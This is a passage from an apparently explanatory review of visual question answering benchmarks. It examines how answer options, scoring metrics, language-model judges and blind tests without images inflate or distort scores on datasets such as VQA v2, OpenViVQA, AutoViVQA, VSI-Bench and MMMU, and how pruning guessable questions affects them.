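On the "other" questions, giving the model the options raised the question-only score by 11.1 points and the score with images by 9.9, so the image contributed slightly less with the options than without them.

The way Agrawal and colleagues chose the options explains much of this. Ten of the 18 are always the most popular answers in the dataset: "yes", "no", the numbers 1 to 4 and four colours. They included these so that a model couldn't recognise a yes/no question from its options. But when a question asks what a man is holding, a model can rule out all ten from the wording. That leaves the correct answer, up to three guesses from people who had not seen the picture, and at least four random answers, many of which won't fit the question.

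Options can also reveal the answer through their style, as in the driving benchmark where Gemini had written the wrong options, or through their order. One 2026 study of 3D reasoning tested the effect of order. Models saw two views of an object made of 10 to 15 blocks and had to say how many blocks it contained. In one version they produced the number themselves, and in another they chose from five numbers listed in order of size, where the correct number was always third. Random guessing among the five would score 20%.

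| Model | Own answer, with images | Five options, with images | Five options, no images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma4-31B | 35.0% | 78.0% | 100.0% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 39.8% | 91.8% | 56.0% |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | 22.2% | 80.0% | 86.8% |

Without the images, Gemma4-31B chose the third option every time and got a perfect score. It did worse with the images, presumably because they sometimes led it to choose a different number. Across the twelve open-weight models, the fixed layout raised accuracy with images by an average of 39 points, a gain that did not require better counting.

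The models had not been trained on this layout, so they must already have had the preference. It could be for the third position or for the middle value, and the experiment can't separate these because the correct option was always both. Shuffling the options to repair the benchmark would remove the position clue, but a model could still choose the middle value. The benchmark's builders would also have to vary how many of the wrong numbers are larger than the right one. Letting the three models reason before they answered lowered their average score without images from 80.9% to 55.3%, which is still far above chance.

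Requiring the models to produce their own numbers did not always prevent guessing either. Without images, GLM-4.6V-Flash answered "10" to every block-counting question and scored 34.0%, compared with 22.2% with images. When asked how many floors of the object were visible, all three models always answered "3" without the images and scored 43%.

### OpenViVQA's case for free-form answers

In presenting OpenViVQA, Nguyen and colleagues argue that datasets with free-form answers "eliminate the language-prior phenomenon". They regard the language prior as a form of class imbalance, in which a classifier learns to favour the most common categories, and reason that without categories there is no imbalance. The AutoViVQA paper repeats a milder version of the claim in a comparison table, crediting OpenViVQA with "reduced bias via open-ended format".

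OpenViVQA has 11,199 photographs and 37,914 questions about them, each with one reference answer. Nguyen and colleagues found the photographs by searching Google Images for Vietnamese phrases such as "eateries in Hanoi". Crowd workers then wrote at least three question-answer pairs for most images. The guidelines encouraged answers in phrases or sentences and ruled out yes/no questions and questions that offer a choice between alternatives. Answers average 6.9 words, and about 36% are full sentences.

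The paper defines answers as closed if a dataset meets either of two conditions:

- All of its answers are single words or phrases.
- Models that select answers from a fixed set do better on it than models that compose answers.

A dataset counts as closed if none of its answers are sentences or if classifiers have done better on it. Any other dataset has open-ended answers. ViVQA meets the first condition. VQA v2 contains 45,775 sentence answers, so it counts as closed only under the second.

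This makes the definition depend on which models people have tested. A new classifier could turn an open-ended dataset into a closed one even if no question changed. Nguyen and colleagues' own results show the problem. In the table below, BLEU, METEOR, ROUGE-L and CIDEr all measure, in different ways, how closely the wording of an answer matches the reference.

| Model | How it answers | BLEU-1 | BLEU-4 | METEOR | ROUGE-L | CIDEr |
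|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAAA | selects | 0.009 | 0.000 | 0.053 | 0.061 | 0.12 |
| LoRRA | selects | 0.192 | 0.092 | 0.127 | 0.214 | 0.80 |
| MCAN | selects | 0.237 | 0.118 | 0.153 | 0.272 | 1.06 |
| FST | composes | 0.171 | 0.058 | 0.116 | 0.201 | 0.61 |
| M4C | composes | 0.374 | 0.160 | 0.211 | 0.379 | 1.51 |
| QuMLAG | composes | 0.355 | 0.204 | 0.213 | 0.379 | 1.71 |
| MLPAG | composes | 0.381 | 0.189 | 0.223 | 0.377 | 1.61 |

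Nguyen and colleagues write that their own models, FST, QuMLAG and MLPAG, did better than all the existing models, but FST scored below LoRRA and MCAN, two of the three classifiers, on every metric. Someone who had tested only FST and MCAN would have had to conclude that the dataset was closed.

The pairs of related models provide better evidence for composing answers. FST is based on SAAA, QuMLAG on MCAN and MLPAG on LoRRA, and in each pair the model that composes answers did much better. The two groups used different training settings, so the comparison isn't perfectly controlled. Nguyen and colleagues also had to replace the classifiers' original training method, because it failed on this dataset and most of the classifiers' scores fell to nearly zero. SAAA's results suggest that it never learnt the task properly. Even so, a classifier can only repeat whole answers from its list, so it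 is bound to have difficulty when most answers are several words long.

### Whether the prior is gone

None of this tests the claim about language priors. In the earlier formula, the best score without the image depends on the average score that one answer earns across all questions with the same wording, not on the answer format. If most bananas in a dataset are yellow, "the banana is yellow" is as easy to guess as "yellow".

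Free-form answers can lower the score for guessing under exact match, because people phrase the same answer differently. If half of the reference answers to questions about the colour of a banana are "yellow" and the other half are "it is yellow", a model that guesses "yellow" matches only half of them. A model that looks at the image and answers "yellow" gets the same score, so the format lowers both scores without making the image more useful.

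OpenViVQA's guidelines also restrict some answers to a short list. Workers could use only twelve colours, and had to leave colour out if none fitted. They could not use quantities above ten. If all twelve colours were equally common, a guess would be right about 8% of the time, and any imbalance would raise that. Nguyen and colleagues introduced these limits because workers were using colour and number words inconsistently, and the limits probably do save some correct answers from losing marks. But they also reduce the important word in many answers to a choice from a dozen possibilities. The paper scores this word separately, by checking whether the colour or number in a model's answer matches the reference.

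All seven models did worse on questions about locations than on those about colours and quantities. This may be entirely because locations are harder to describe, but they are also the only one of the three types without a fixed vocabulary.

Banning yes/no questions is an improvement, since they are among the easiest to guess in VQA v1. It does not remove visual priming, however, because the workers could still see the picture.

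Nguyen and colleagues report no results with the images withheld, which would test their claim directly. The closest evidence is their separate analysis of questions that involve text in the photograph, such as a shop sign. QuMLAG can't read text in images, while M4C has a component for copying it into answers. On these questions, M4C scored higher on BLEU-1 (0.332 to 0.306) and QuMLAG scored higher on BLEU-4 (0.165 to 0.130). Some of the questions mention a sign only to identify an object, so a model could answer those without reading. M4C also made little use of its reading ability. Still, QuMLAG scored about as well as M4C without access to the text, which suggests that much of the score came from something other than reading.

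### Credit for repeating the question

Some of it came from the question. Vietnamese speakers often answer in a full sentence that repeats the question's words, and the models learnt to do the same. Nguyen and colleagues measured how many of the words in the composed answers came from the question, grouped by the length of the reference answer:

| Length of reference answer | Share of the model's words repeated from the question |
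|---|---|
| Up to 5 words | 9.29% |
| 6 to 10 | 13% |
| 11 to 15 | 13.13% |
| Over 15 | 10.87% |

The models scored highest on answers of 6 to 10 words, and Nguyen and colleagues attribute this to the repeated words. Repetition can't be the full explanation, because the share of repeated words is practically the same in answers of 11 to 15 words, on which the models did worse. Most answers in the dataset have 6 to 10 words, so the models also had the most training on that length.

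To see how repetition earns marks, consider the paper's example, "chiếc xe đạp đang được dựng ở đâu?", which asks where the bike is leaning. The reference answer is "chiếc xe đạp đang được dựng ở bên cạnh cái giếng", which places it next to the well. BLEU-1 is the share of words in the model's answer that also occur in the reference, multiplied by a penalty for answers that are too short:

BLEU-1 = (matching words / c) × min(1, exp(1 − r / c))

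Here c is the length of the model's answer and r is the length of the reference. A repeated word can match only as many times as it occurs in the reference. In the invented answers below, each Vietnamese syllable counts as a word, so the reference has 11 words.

| Model's answer | Meaning | Matching words | Length penalty | BLEU-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| chiếc xe đạp đang được dựng ở phía sau ngôi nhà | the bike is leaning behind the house | 7 of 11 | 1.00 | 0.64 |
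| chiếc xe đạp đang được dựng ở bên cạnh cái cây | the bike is leaning next to the tree | 10 of 11 | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| bên cạnh cái giếng | next to the well | 4 of 4 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| cạnh giếng | by the well | 2 of 2 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Both long answers are wrong but score far higher than the two short ones, which are right. In the first row, all seven matching words come from the question, so a model could produce them without seeing the photograph. That answer scores 0.57 on BLEU-4, which also compares sequences of up to four words, while the best model in the paper averaged 0.20.

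In practice, BLEU calculates the length penalty from the total length of all the answers, so one short answer among many long ones would lower the score only slightly. The last two rows apply to a model whose answers were always this short. The example also repeats an unusually large number of words from the question. If about 13% of the words in a typical answer come from the question, an eight-word answer repeats roughly one question word, so copying alone probably accounts for a modest part of the scores.

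Familiar sentence patterns can add to this. Suppose 100 questions ask about the colour of a shirt. The reference answer is "the shirt is white" for 50 of them and the same sentence with another colour for the rest. A model that always guesses white would score 50% on one-word answers marked by exact match. If it answers "the shirt is white" every time, BLEU-1 gives it 1 for each of the 50 correct answers and 0.75 for each of the others, an average of 0.875. Changing from short answers to sentences would have made guessing look much more successful.

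CIDEr reduces this problem by giving less weight to words that are common throughout the dataset. That helps with "the" and "is", but "bicycle" is fairly rare across all questions, so it keeps a high weight even though it already appears in the question.

### Correct answers that are too long

The opposite error tends to occur with AutoViVQA. Its reference answers are at most about ten words long, and many are just a short phrase. In the AutoViVQA paper, Nguyen and colleagues (a different group from OpenViVQA's) tested eight systems, including Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had written the questions and answers. Precision is the share of the words in a model's answer that occur in the reference, recall is the share of the reference's words that occur in the model's answer, and F1 combines the two.

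| Model | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vintern, before fine-tuning | 0.12% | 17.52% | 19.87% | 17.55% |
| Vintern, fine-tuned | 13.01% | 52.47% | 55.12% | 53.76% |
| ViT5_ViT | 7.97% | 46.84% | 50.33% | 48.52% |
| BARTPhoBEiT | 8.81% | 45.30% | 46.48% | 45.88% |
| GPT-5 | 10.84% | 47.20% | 55.20% | 50.89% |
| LLaMA 3.2 | 0.36% | 23.96% | 73.71% | 36.16% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.55% | 27.20% | 74.10% | 39.79% |
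| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.22% | 24.43% | 76.66% | 24.75% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest recall but almost the lowest accuracy, at 0.22%. If the test set is a tenth of the dataset, as the paper describes, that is about eight correct answers out of roughly 3,700. This is hard to believe, since Gemini wrote the questions itself.

The length of Gemini 2.5 Flash's answers explains most of this. Since precision and recall count the same matching words, dividing recall by precision gives the length of a model's answers relative to the references. Gemini 2.5 Flash's answers were about three times as long as the references (76.66 / 24.43 = 3.1). The ratio is 3.1 for LLaMA 3.2 and 2.7 for Gemini 2.0 Flash, the other two systems with high recall and accuracy below 1%, compared with 1.2 for GPT-5.

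If a model answers the question about the fire hydrant with "The fire hydrant is located on the street" and the reference is "On the street", recall is 100%, precision is 3/8 (37.5%) and exact match is 0. Repeating the question in this way earned marks on OpenViVQA.

Nguyen and colleagues interpret the low precision of the general-purpose models as a lack of "semantic control", and suggest that data like theirs can reduce invented details. But they ran the models with default settings and did not adapt the prompts to each one, and the length of the answers is enough to explain the low precision, even if no details were invented. Recall does not measure correctness either. A long answer can include most of the reference's words because it names several possibilities or because the words are common.

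Fine-tuning (further training) on AutoViVQA raised the accuracy of Vintern, a Vietnamese vision-language model, from 0.12% to 13.01%, ahead of GPT-5. Shorter answers can't explain the improvement, because Vintern's answers were already about the right length before fine-tuning, with a length ratio of 1.1. Afterwards, they shared many more words with the reference answers. Vintern may have become better at interpreting the photographs, learnt Gemini's usual phrases, or learnt which answers were common, but these scores don't show which. They also don't show that it understands images better than GPT-5, which presumably hadn't been fine-tuned on AutoViVQA.

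One number in the table doesn't fit the others. F1 is

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

which gives Gemini 2.5 Flash 37.05%, not 24.75%. An average of separate F1 scores for each question could differ from the result of this formula. However, the formula reproduces six of the eight rows exactly, so the paper seems to have calculated those from the overall precision and recall. The remaining exception is Vintern before fine-tuning, where the difference is only about one point. With the corrected figure, Gemini 2.5 Flash would move from seventh place on F1 to sixth, just ahead of LLaMA 3.2.

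The ranking depends heavily on the metric. Fine-tuned Vintern is best on accuracy and F1, Gemini 2.5 Flash on recall, and BARTPhoBEiT on BLEU and CIDEr. BARTPhoBEiT has a BLEU score of 0.433 and no other system scores above 0.062, although several matched the words in the reference answers at least as well. The gap would make sense if BARTPhoBEiT's figure were BLEU-1 and the others BLEU-4, but the paper doesn't specify which version it used.

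### Language models as judges

Agrawal and colleagues avoided metrics like BLEU for VQA v1 because such metrics amount to exact match on one-word answers and had agreed poorly with people's judgements of image captions. They also rejected measures of similarity in meaning, because these often treat "left" and "right" as nearly the same. A language model can in principle match equivalent phrases without confusing opposites.

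Mañas and colleagues developed one of the first such judges for VQA, called LAVE. They first sorted the 400 wrongly rejected answers mentioned earlier by cause. In 34.25% of cases, the question had several valid answers, as with "What are the sticks for?", where both "balance" and "pushing" are reasonable. In 27.75%, the model's answer was more or less detailed or wordy than the references, and in 21% it was a synonym. Some answers fit more than one category.

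LAVE scores an answer as follows:

1. A program removes any reference answer that occurs less than a quarter as often as the most common one.
2. A language model receives instructions, eight worked examples, the question, the remaining references and the answer to be scored. It does not receive the image.
3. It explains its reasoning, then gives a rating from 1 to 3.
4. A program converts the rating to 0, 0.5 or 1.

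Mañas and colleagues checked the results against the human judgements they had collected. With GPT-3.5 as the judge, LAVE's rank correlation with people was 0.69, compared with 0.60 for VQA accuracy and only 0.31 for BERTScore, which measures similarity of meaning. LAVE's advantage was largest on benchmarks with only one reference answer per question. On one of these, VG-QA, the correlation for answers by the model BLIP-2 rose from 0.41 to 0.60.

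On some VQA v2 answers from BLIP, an older model, VQA accuracy did slightly better, at 0.85 against 0.84. BLIP's answers were wrong more often, and exact match is good at rejecting wrong answers, while GPT-3.5 sometimes accepted them. It accepted "sink" as an answer to "What is this kind of sink called?" and "refrigerator" for "What does this device generally do?" The first answer only repeats a word from the question, so a judge can also reward copying.

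Judges can correct scores that are too low because of wording. But like people, they accept lucky guesses, so they do not screen out answers that a model could have given without the image.

More recent judges agree with people more closely. *Diagram-MMU* (2026), a benchmark of scientific diagrams, had three graduate students mark answers as correct, incorrect or not attempted. The judge matched the majority verdict 97.5% of the time. Its kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, was 0.937, about the same as the 0.915 among the students. On the 70 most subjective cases, the judge's kappa fell to 0.839. These are strong results, but a 2.5% error rate could still matter when comparing two models less than a point apart, especially if the judge's errors tend to favour one of them.

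The students had not seen the judge's verdicts, which makes this comparison more convincing than the one in *Rethinking RAG in Long Videos* (2026), where annotators saw each verdict and decided whether it was right. In a check of 300 verdicts, the annotators agreed with the judge 95.8% of the time and with each other 93.7% of the time. People who see a plausible verdict may be inclined to accept it, so the true agreement could be lower.

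*What Users Leave Unsaid* (2026) also had people rate 250 verdicts that GPT-5-mini had already given as a judge, and their ratings had a correlation of 0.82. Most of the disagreements came from the judge matching keywords superficially or being too lenient, much the same faults as LAVE had with the sink and the refrigerator. Four judges, all from OpenAI or Google, correlated with one another at 0.86 to 0.90. That is slightly higher than the figure for people, so agreement between judges may partly reflect shared faults.

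Reference answers help a judge to reject wrong answers, but they also make its scores depend on how complete the references are. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026), which concerns text-only questions, reports that judges without references tend to accept too many wrong answers, while judges given only references give low scores to correct answers that the references leave out. Averaging several judges doesn't correct an error that they all make. Correct answers could easily be marked down in OpenViVQA too, where each question has one reference. If the bicycle is next to a well and in front of a house, and the reference mentions only the well, a judge might reject "in front of the house". Showing the judge the photograph could prevent this, but only if the judge interprets it correctly. Mañas and colleagues found that adding a written description of the image to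 LAVE brought hardly any improvement overall.

A judge can also make mistakes by relying on its own knowledge. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) studies such failures in judges that are supposed to follow the reference answer. In visual question answering, this could bring a language prior into the scoring. If a photograph shows a blue banana and the reference is "blue", a judge that relied on its general knowledge instead might score "yellow" higher, rewarding the guess that the question was designed to detect.

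*Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) warns that language-model judges' explanations often appear coherent even when they are wrong, and that small changes to the input can completely change the results. It also lists verbosity bias, a tendency to favour longer answers. On AutoViVQA, a judge with this bias would probably accept many of Gemini's long answers that exact match rejects, possibly including some wrong ones. The AutoViVQA paper mentions research on language-model judges in its abstract, but its results table includes only metrics that compare wording.

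## Testing without the image and removing the shortcuts

Even with better scoring, a model can earn points on questions it answers without the image. Blind tests, which withhold the image, can measure how many points it earns this way. In recent tests, models answered more than half of the questions in some popular benchmarks from the text alone. But readers can easily mistake a blind score for the amount by which a benchmark overstates a model's ability, and removing the guessable questions causes other problems.

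### Blind scores on current benchmarks

In *MMGist*, Yuan, Ruan and colleagues (2026) tested 18 benchmarks with a total of 23,250 questions. Five smaller models from different companies, including GPT-5-Mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, received the text of each question without its image and answered it eight times. The models averaged 66.7% correct on AI2D, a set of questions about schematic diagrams, and 51.2% on MMMU, a set of university-level problems with figures.

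Blind scores were much closer to chance in *HumanVQA*, where 20 models scored 49–60% without the images and 57–94% with them. The researchers drew 96 questions from each of ten benchmark subsets and cut each question to two options, the correct answer and a random wrong one, so that guessing would score 50%. Random guessing on 960 questions would usually score between 47% and 53%, and eight of the 20 blind scores were in that range. Gemini 3.8 Flash, the best model with images, scored 93.5% with them and 55.2% without. Many of these questions are about small details or the positions of objects, which general knowledge can't supply.

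*MIRAGE* reports much higher blind scores. The researchers tested GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro on six benchmarks, three of them medical, without providing the images or telling the models they were missing. The models kept on average 70–80% of the accuracy they had with images. The share ranged from 60% to 99% across benchmarks and was highest on the medical ones. These ratios include correct answers due to chance, so some of them overstate how well the models can answer without images. For example, the questions from VQA-RAD, a radiology benchmark, all have yes/no answers. If a model scored 70% on such questions with the images, random guessing would score about 50%, or 71% of the model's accuracy.

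The same researchers also trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model that can't process images, on ReXVQA, a benchmark of about 696,000 four-option questions about chest X-rays. They used 100,000 of the public training questions, without the X-rays. On held-out test questions, the model ranked above all the leading vision-language models in the comparison and beat the radiologists by more than 10% on average. It came out about nine months before ReXVQA did, so it had probably not memorised the test answers. It must have learnt patterns that the training and test questions share. The result does not show that the vision-language models or the radiologists used these patterns, since they had not had the same training.

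Blind scores also depend on how the model is prompted. *MIRAGE* repeated the test on GPT-5.1 with an added instruction saying that the image had been removed and asking for a best guess. Accuracy fell on all three benchmarks tested. On MMMU-Pro, a harder version of MMMU, it fell in 23 of 30 subjects and rose in five. Telling the model to guess can therefore make a blind test miss questions that the model would otherwise get right. The researchers think that a model which assumes an image is present uses hidden patterns that it ignores when told to guess, though they have not identified the mechanism. Their standard prompts also named the benchmark, which raised accuracy significantly and suggests that the models had learnt something about these benchmarks in training.

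In one case, removing the visual input raised scores. Korkut, Bravo Sarmiento and colleagues (2026), in *From Accuracy to Visual Dependence*, tested four open vision-language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions about videos of traffic accidents. The models answered once with 16 frames from the video and once with none. The table shows their average scores.

| Benchmark | Chance | No video | With video |
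|---|---|---|---|
| MM-AU | 20.0% | 53.3% | 48.6% |
| AccidentBench | 25.2% | 30.0% | 33.1% |
| SUTD-TrafficQA | 25.0% | 30.9% | 42.7% |
| VRU-Accident | 25.0% | 46.9% | 62.6% |

On MM-AU, all four models scored lower with the video than without it. The difference was only about six questions for LLaVA-OneVision, but 9.5 points for InternVL 3.5. A shortage of frames does not seem to be the reason, because InternVL 2.5 did worse with 64 frames than with 8, and worse still with 256.

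Repeated wording in the answers is a likely explanation. One sentence pattern is the correct answer 234 times in MM-AU. Korkut and colleagues show one question that every model answered correctly without the video by choosing this pattern, and another that every model got wrong by choosing a very similar sentence. If models prefer a sentence that is often correct, anything that draws them away from it can lower their scores, even if they get some information from the video. Something similar may have happened in the block-counting test, where a model that always chose the middle option did worse once it received the images.

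### From a blind score to the amount of inflation

A blind score combines at least four things: luck, knowledge of the world, memorised test questions, and artefacts from the way the benchmark was made. Only the artefacts are a fault in how the questions were constructed, and the score alone doesn't show how much each of the four contributed.

Brown and colleagues tested versions of LLaVA-OneVision with language models of different sizes, with and without visual input. On MMMU, a larger language model raised accuracy more than the images did, as one would expect if many answers depend on knowledge. On VSI-Bench, which asks about distances, sizes and numbers of objects in filmed rooms, a larger language model made almost no difference when the models were not shown the video.

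A blind score therefore partly measures the model. Without the images, Qwen2.5-7B, which Brown and colleagues also tested, scored 34.9% on MMMU's validation questions, while the newer models in MMGist averaged 51.2% on MMMU. The questions and prompts may differ, but the newer models' greater knowledge probably explains part of the gap. If so, a benchmark's blind score will rise as language models improve, even if its questions stay the same.

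Korkut and colleagues define two simple measures that take out the effect of chance:

Blind Gap = blind score − chance

Visual Gain = full score − blind score

In HumanVQA, where chance was 50%, GPT-4.1 scored 59.6% without the images and 87.0% with them. Its Blind Gap, the score without images minus chance, was 9.6 points, and its Visual Gain, the improvement from adding the images, was 27.4 points. Random guessing would score about 50%, so it would be wrong to treat all 59.6 points as inflation.

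To estimate the inflation, suppose that a model either knows the answer to a question or guesses evenly between the options. Then

share of answers known = (score − chance) / (100% − chance)

GPT-4.1 answered 9.6 of 50 questions (19.2%) correctly without the images and 37 (74%) with them. If none of the questions could be answered from the text alone, its score would depend on how many of the 19.2% it could also have answered from the images.

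| Questions answerable from the text | Score without text clues | Inflation |
|---|---|---|
| The picture would have been enough for all of them | 87.0% | 0 points |
| The picture would have been enough as often as on other questions | 83.9% | 3.1 points |
| The picture would have been enough for none of them | 77.4% | 9.6 points |

In the last row, the model can answer only 74 − 19.2 = 54.8% of the questions without guessing, and it guesses half of the rest correctly. In the middle row, the picture is enough to answer a share v of all questions, so the model has to guess only on the (1 − v) × (1 − 0.192) of questions where both sources fail. Setting this equal to 0.26 gives v = 0.678, and guessing correctly on half of the questions that the picture doesn't answer brings the score to 83.9%.

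Under these assumptions, the Blind Gap is the most that text clues can have added to the score. A model can have a large Blind Gap and no inflation from text, because it may use the picture whenever it has one. However, the true inflation can be larger than the Blind Gap, because a blind test misses shortcuts that combine the question with the image, such as answering "tennis" whenever there is a racket, and a poor prompt can make a model miss clues it would otherwise use.

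A model that scores near chance without the image needs something from the image, but it may not examine the relevant part. *Seeing without Looking* (Lan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested seven open models on POPE and two other benchmarks, and all of them fell to near chance without an image. But removing a random 75% of the image data that reaches the language model lowered the POPE accuracy of Qwen3-4B and LLaVA-1.5-7B by only about 3%.

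Lan and colleagues then altered photographs for which the correct answer to POPE's question was "yes". Qwen3-VL-32B answered "yes" for 96% of the original photographs, 90% after a program blacked out the object, and 74% after it blacked out the whole rectangle containing the object. The 90% figure may be higher because a blacked-out shape can still show the object's outline. But when an image generator replaced the object with something unrelated, six models still answered "yes" 27–63% of the time. They were evidently relying in part on the surrounding scene, since a baseball field, for example, suggests a baseball glove.

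### Training on the test set

Untrained models can miss patterns that a trained model would use, as the driving benchmark showed. Brown and colleagues therefore recommend training a text-only model on the test questions themselves. As described earlier, the test set is split into five parts, and the model answers the questions in each part after training on the other four. This takes about 20 minutes with Qwen2.5-7B on four data-centre chips. The random forest in the table is a simpler alternative to the language model.

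| Benchmark | Blind, untrained | Blind, trained on test text | Gain in points | Always the most common answer | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CV-Bench | 40.1% | 73.4% | 33.3 | 43.1% | 75.5% |
| VSI-Bench | 25.0% | 56.4% | 31.4 | 34.0% | 43.5% |
| MMMU | 34.9% | 43.5% | 8.6 | | |
| VideoMME | 35.3% | 41.7% | 6.4 | | |

On CV-Bench and VSI-Bench, which both use question templates, the untrained model did worse than a program that always gives the most common answer. An ordinary blind test would have made VSI-Bench look almost free of shortcuts. Training helped much less on MMMU and VideoMME, whose questions were written by people or language models.

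The gains mentioned earlier, also from Brown and colleagues, are smaller, with a slight loss on MMMU. Both sets of results show far more learnable patterns in the template benchmarks, but only the set with larger gains indicates any in MMMU.

Developers are not supposed to train on test answers, so an honest entrant would not reach 73.4% in this way. But training on similar questions can have a similar effect. Brown and colleagues used VSI-Bench's templates to generate 10,000 new questions about other rooms and trained LLaVA-Video-7B on them. Its score on VSI-Bench rose from 25.9% to 44.7% without the video and from 36.7% to 57.1% with it. The gains of 18.8 and 20.4 points are so similar that most of the apparent progress probably did not come from using the video. Brown and colleagues prefer to look for shortcuts by training on the test set itself, because separate training data may lack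 patterns that arose by accident when someone selected the test questions.

The procedure also gives every question a bias score, which is the probability that the trained model assigned to the correct answer when the question was in the fifth part. For a four-option question, a score of 0.9 means that the text nearly reveals the answer, while a model without any clues would assign 0.25.

### Finding out which clues matter

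The language model shows that patterns exist but not what they are, so Brown and colleagues use a random forest to identify them. A random forest is a program that combines the votes of many decision trees, each of which sorts the questions by a series of simple tests. The researchers first choose which features the trees can use, such as the objects named in the question or how often each object is the correct answer. After training, the program outputs how much each feature contributed. It runs in minutes or less on an ordinary processor.

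For the question "What is the length of the longest dimension" of an object, the average size of that kind of object in the training parts had a feature importance of 0.968 out of a total of 1. The forest scored 61.4% on these questions, compared with 34.0% for the most common answer. Dishwashers had the highest bias scores because their sizes varied little, with a mean of 90 cm and a standard deviation of 3 cm. Ceiling lights had low bias scores, with a mean of 72 cm and a standard deviation of 56 cm.

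Brown and colleagues found other patterns by counting. In CV-Bench's questions about which object is closer, "keyboard" and "clothes" were correct every time they were an option. In VSI-Bench's questions about the order objects appear in, "clock" came fourth in all 50 correct answers that contained it.

The clock pattern is clearly an accident, but dishwashers do come in standard sizes. Brown and colleagues count both as shortcuts because they define a shortcut as any pattern that makes the visual input unnecessary on a task meant to measure vision, whatever the pattern's origin. This rule is sensible for a benchmark of visual measurement but would be a poor one for a general test of a model's usefulness, since people also estimate a dishwasher's size partly from knowledge.

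On CV-Bench, the random forest did slightly better than the language model, but only after the researchers had chosen features to match the templates. On VSI-Bench, it scored 12.9 points lower than the language model. The random forest is also hard to use on benchmarks such as MMMU, where the questions have no fixed structure that would let a program extract features.

### Pruning VSI-Bench

Brown and colleagues then used the random forest's bias scores to remove questions from VSI-Bench. Their method, iterative bias pruning, removes a small batch of questions with high bias scores, retrains the forest on the rest, and recalculates the scores before choosing the next batch. It stops when it reaches a limit on removals or when no remaining score is above a threshold.

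The bias scores need to be recalculated after each removal because removing questions changes the patterns. In CV-Bench, for example, books are closer than the other object in 60 of the 64 questions about them, so those 60 would have high bias scores. Removing all 60 at once would leave four questions in which the answer is never "books", which is a new shortcut. If a program removed them in batches and recalculated each time, the scores would fall as the two answers became equally common, and the program could stop with about four questions for each answer.

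On VSI-Bench, pruning removed 937 of 3,056 questions, or 30.7%. The table gives LLaVA-Video-7B's scores on the original and on the pruned version, VSI-Bench-Debiased, before and after training on the 10,000 similar questions.

| | Original, with video | Original, blind | Pruned, with video | Pruned, blind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 36.7% | 25.9% | 31.3% | 20.3% |
| After training | 57.1% | 44.7% | 48.7% | 32.0% |
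| Gain in points | 20.4 | 18.8 | 17.4 | 11.7 |

Pruning widened the gap between the trained model's scores with and without video from 12.4 to 16.6 points, which made the benchmark a better test of whether a model had learnt to use the video. The untrained model's gap hardly changed, going from 10.8 to 11.0 points. Both of its scores fell by about 5.5 points, so the pruned benchmark was harder for this model but no more dependent on vision.

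Many learnable patterns also remained. The blind model still gained 11.7 points from training, two-thirds of the gain for the model with video. One reason may be that Brown and colleagues used the random forest to choose which questions to remove, although the language model had found far more to exploit in VSI-Bench. Shortcuts that only the language model could detect would have had little influence on that choice.

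### What the repairs cost

Balanced pairs add images instead of removing questions. They lower the score of any model that ignores the picture, whatever patterns it has learnt, and they don't depend on a filtering model. But people have to find or make the second image, and in VQA v2 they could not do so for about a fifth of the questions. Pruning takes less work and needs no new pictures, but it can only remove such questions, not balance them.

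Writers can also test questions on text-only models as they work, as the PoVisLE team did in Polish, so they can rewrite a guessable question instead of discarding it. But artefacts are often visible only across a whole dataset. A writer who has produced three questions about books can't yet see that the books are nearly always closer, and a model that hasn't been trained on the dataset and checks one question at a time may not detect it either.

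*MIRAGE* proposes B-Clean, which removes from a finished benchmark every question that any of the compared models answered correctly without the image. This kind of filtering can leave very little of the benchmark. The researchers applied B-Clean to a comparison of GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro.

| Benchmark | Model | No image | With image | With image, after B-Clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
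| MMMU-Pro (428 of 1,730 questions left) | GPT-5.1 | 47.9% | 76.0% | 67.1% |
| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.6% | 68.0% | 68.2% |
| | Gemini 3 Pro | 44.6% | 81.0% | 72.8% |
| MedXpertQA-MM (514 of 2,000 left) | GPT-5.1 | 43.9% | 65.5% | 41.1% |
| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.2% | 65.9% | 39.1% |
| | Gemini 3 Pro | 37.9% | 77.8% | 52.3% |
| MicroVQA (240 of 1,042 left) | GPT-5.1 | 43.8% | 61.5% | 15.4% |
| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.9% | 63.5% | 22.1% |
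| | Gemini 3 Pro | 32.1% | 68.8% | 23.2% |

B-Clean removes many questions only because a model guessed correctly. If three models guess independently among four options, at least one of them is right on 1 − 0.75³ = 58% of the questions. With five options, as in MicroVQA and MedXpertQA-MM, the figure is 49%. B-Clean would therefore discard about half the questions even in a sound benchmark.

The scores after cleaning are also hard to interpret. On MicroVQA, the models scored 15–23% with the images, where guessing would normally give 20%. But B-Clean keeps only questions that every model got wrong without the image, so a model that repeated its blind answers would now score 0%. The low scores therefore don't show that the models can't use microscope images. The researchers warn against treating the scores as absolute or comparing them with those of models that weren't part of the cleaning.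 They do point out that the ranking changed on two of the three benchmarks. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro swapped places on both, ending up about five questions apart on MMMU-Pro and ten on MedXpertQA-MM, while Gemini 3 Pro stayed first throughout.

MMGist's text filter is less sensitive to lucky guesses. It removes a multiple-choice question if the five models' average accuracy without the image is above 50%, and a yes/no question if it is above 80%. If each of the five models picked one of four options at random, at least three would be right on only about 10% of the questions. The filter still removed 9,465 questions, or 40.7%. Yuan and colleagues then removed questions that nearly all models answered correctly with the image, and others with wrong or ambiguous reference answers, leaving 7,262 of the original 23,250 questions.

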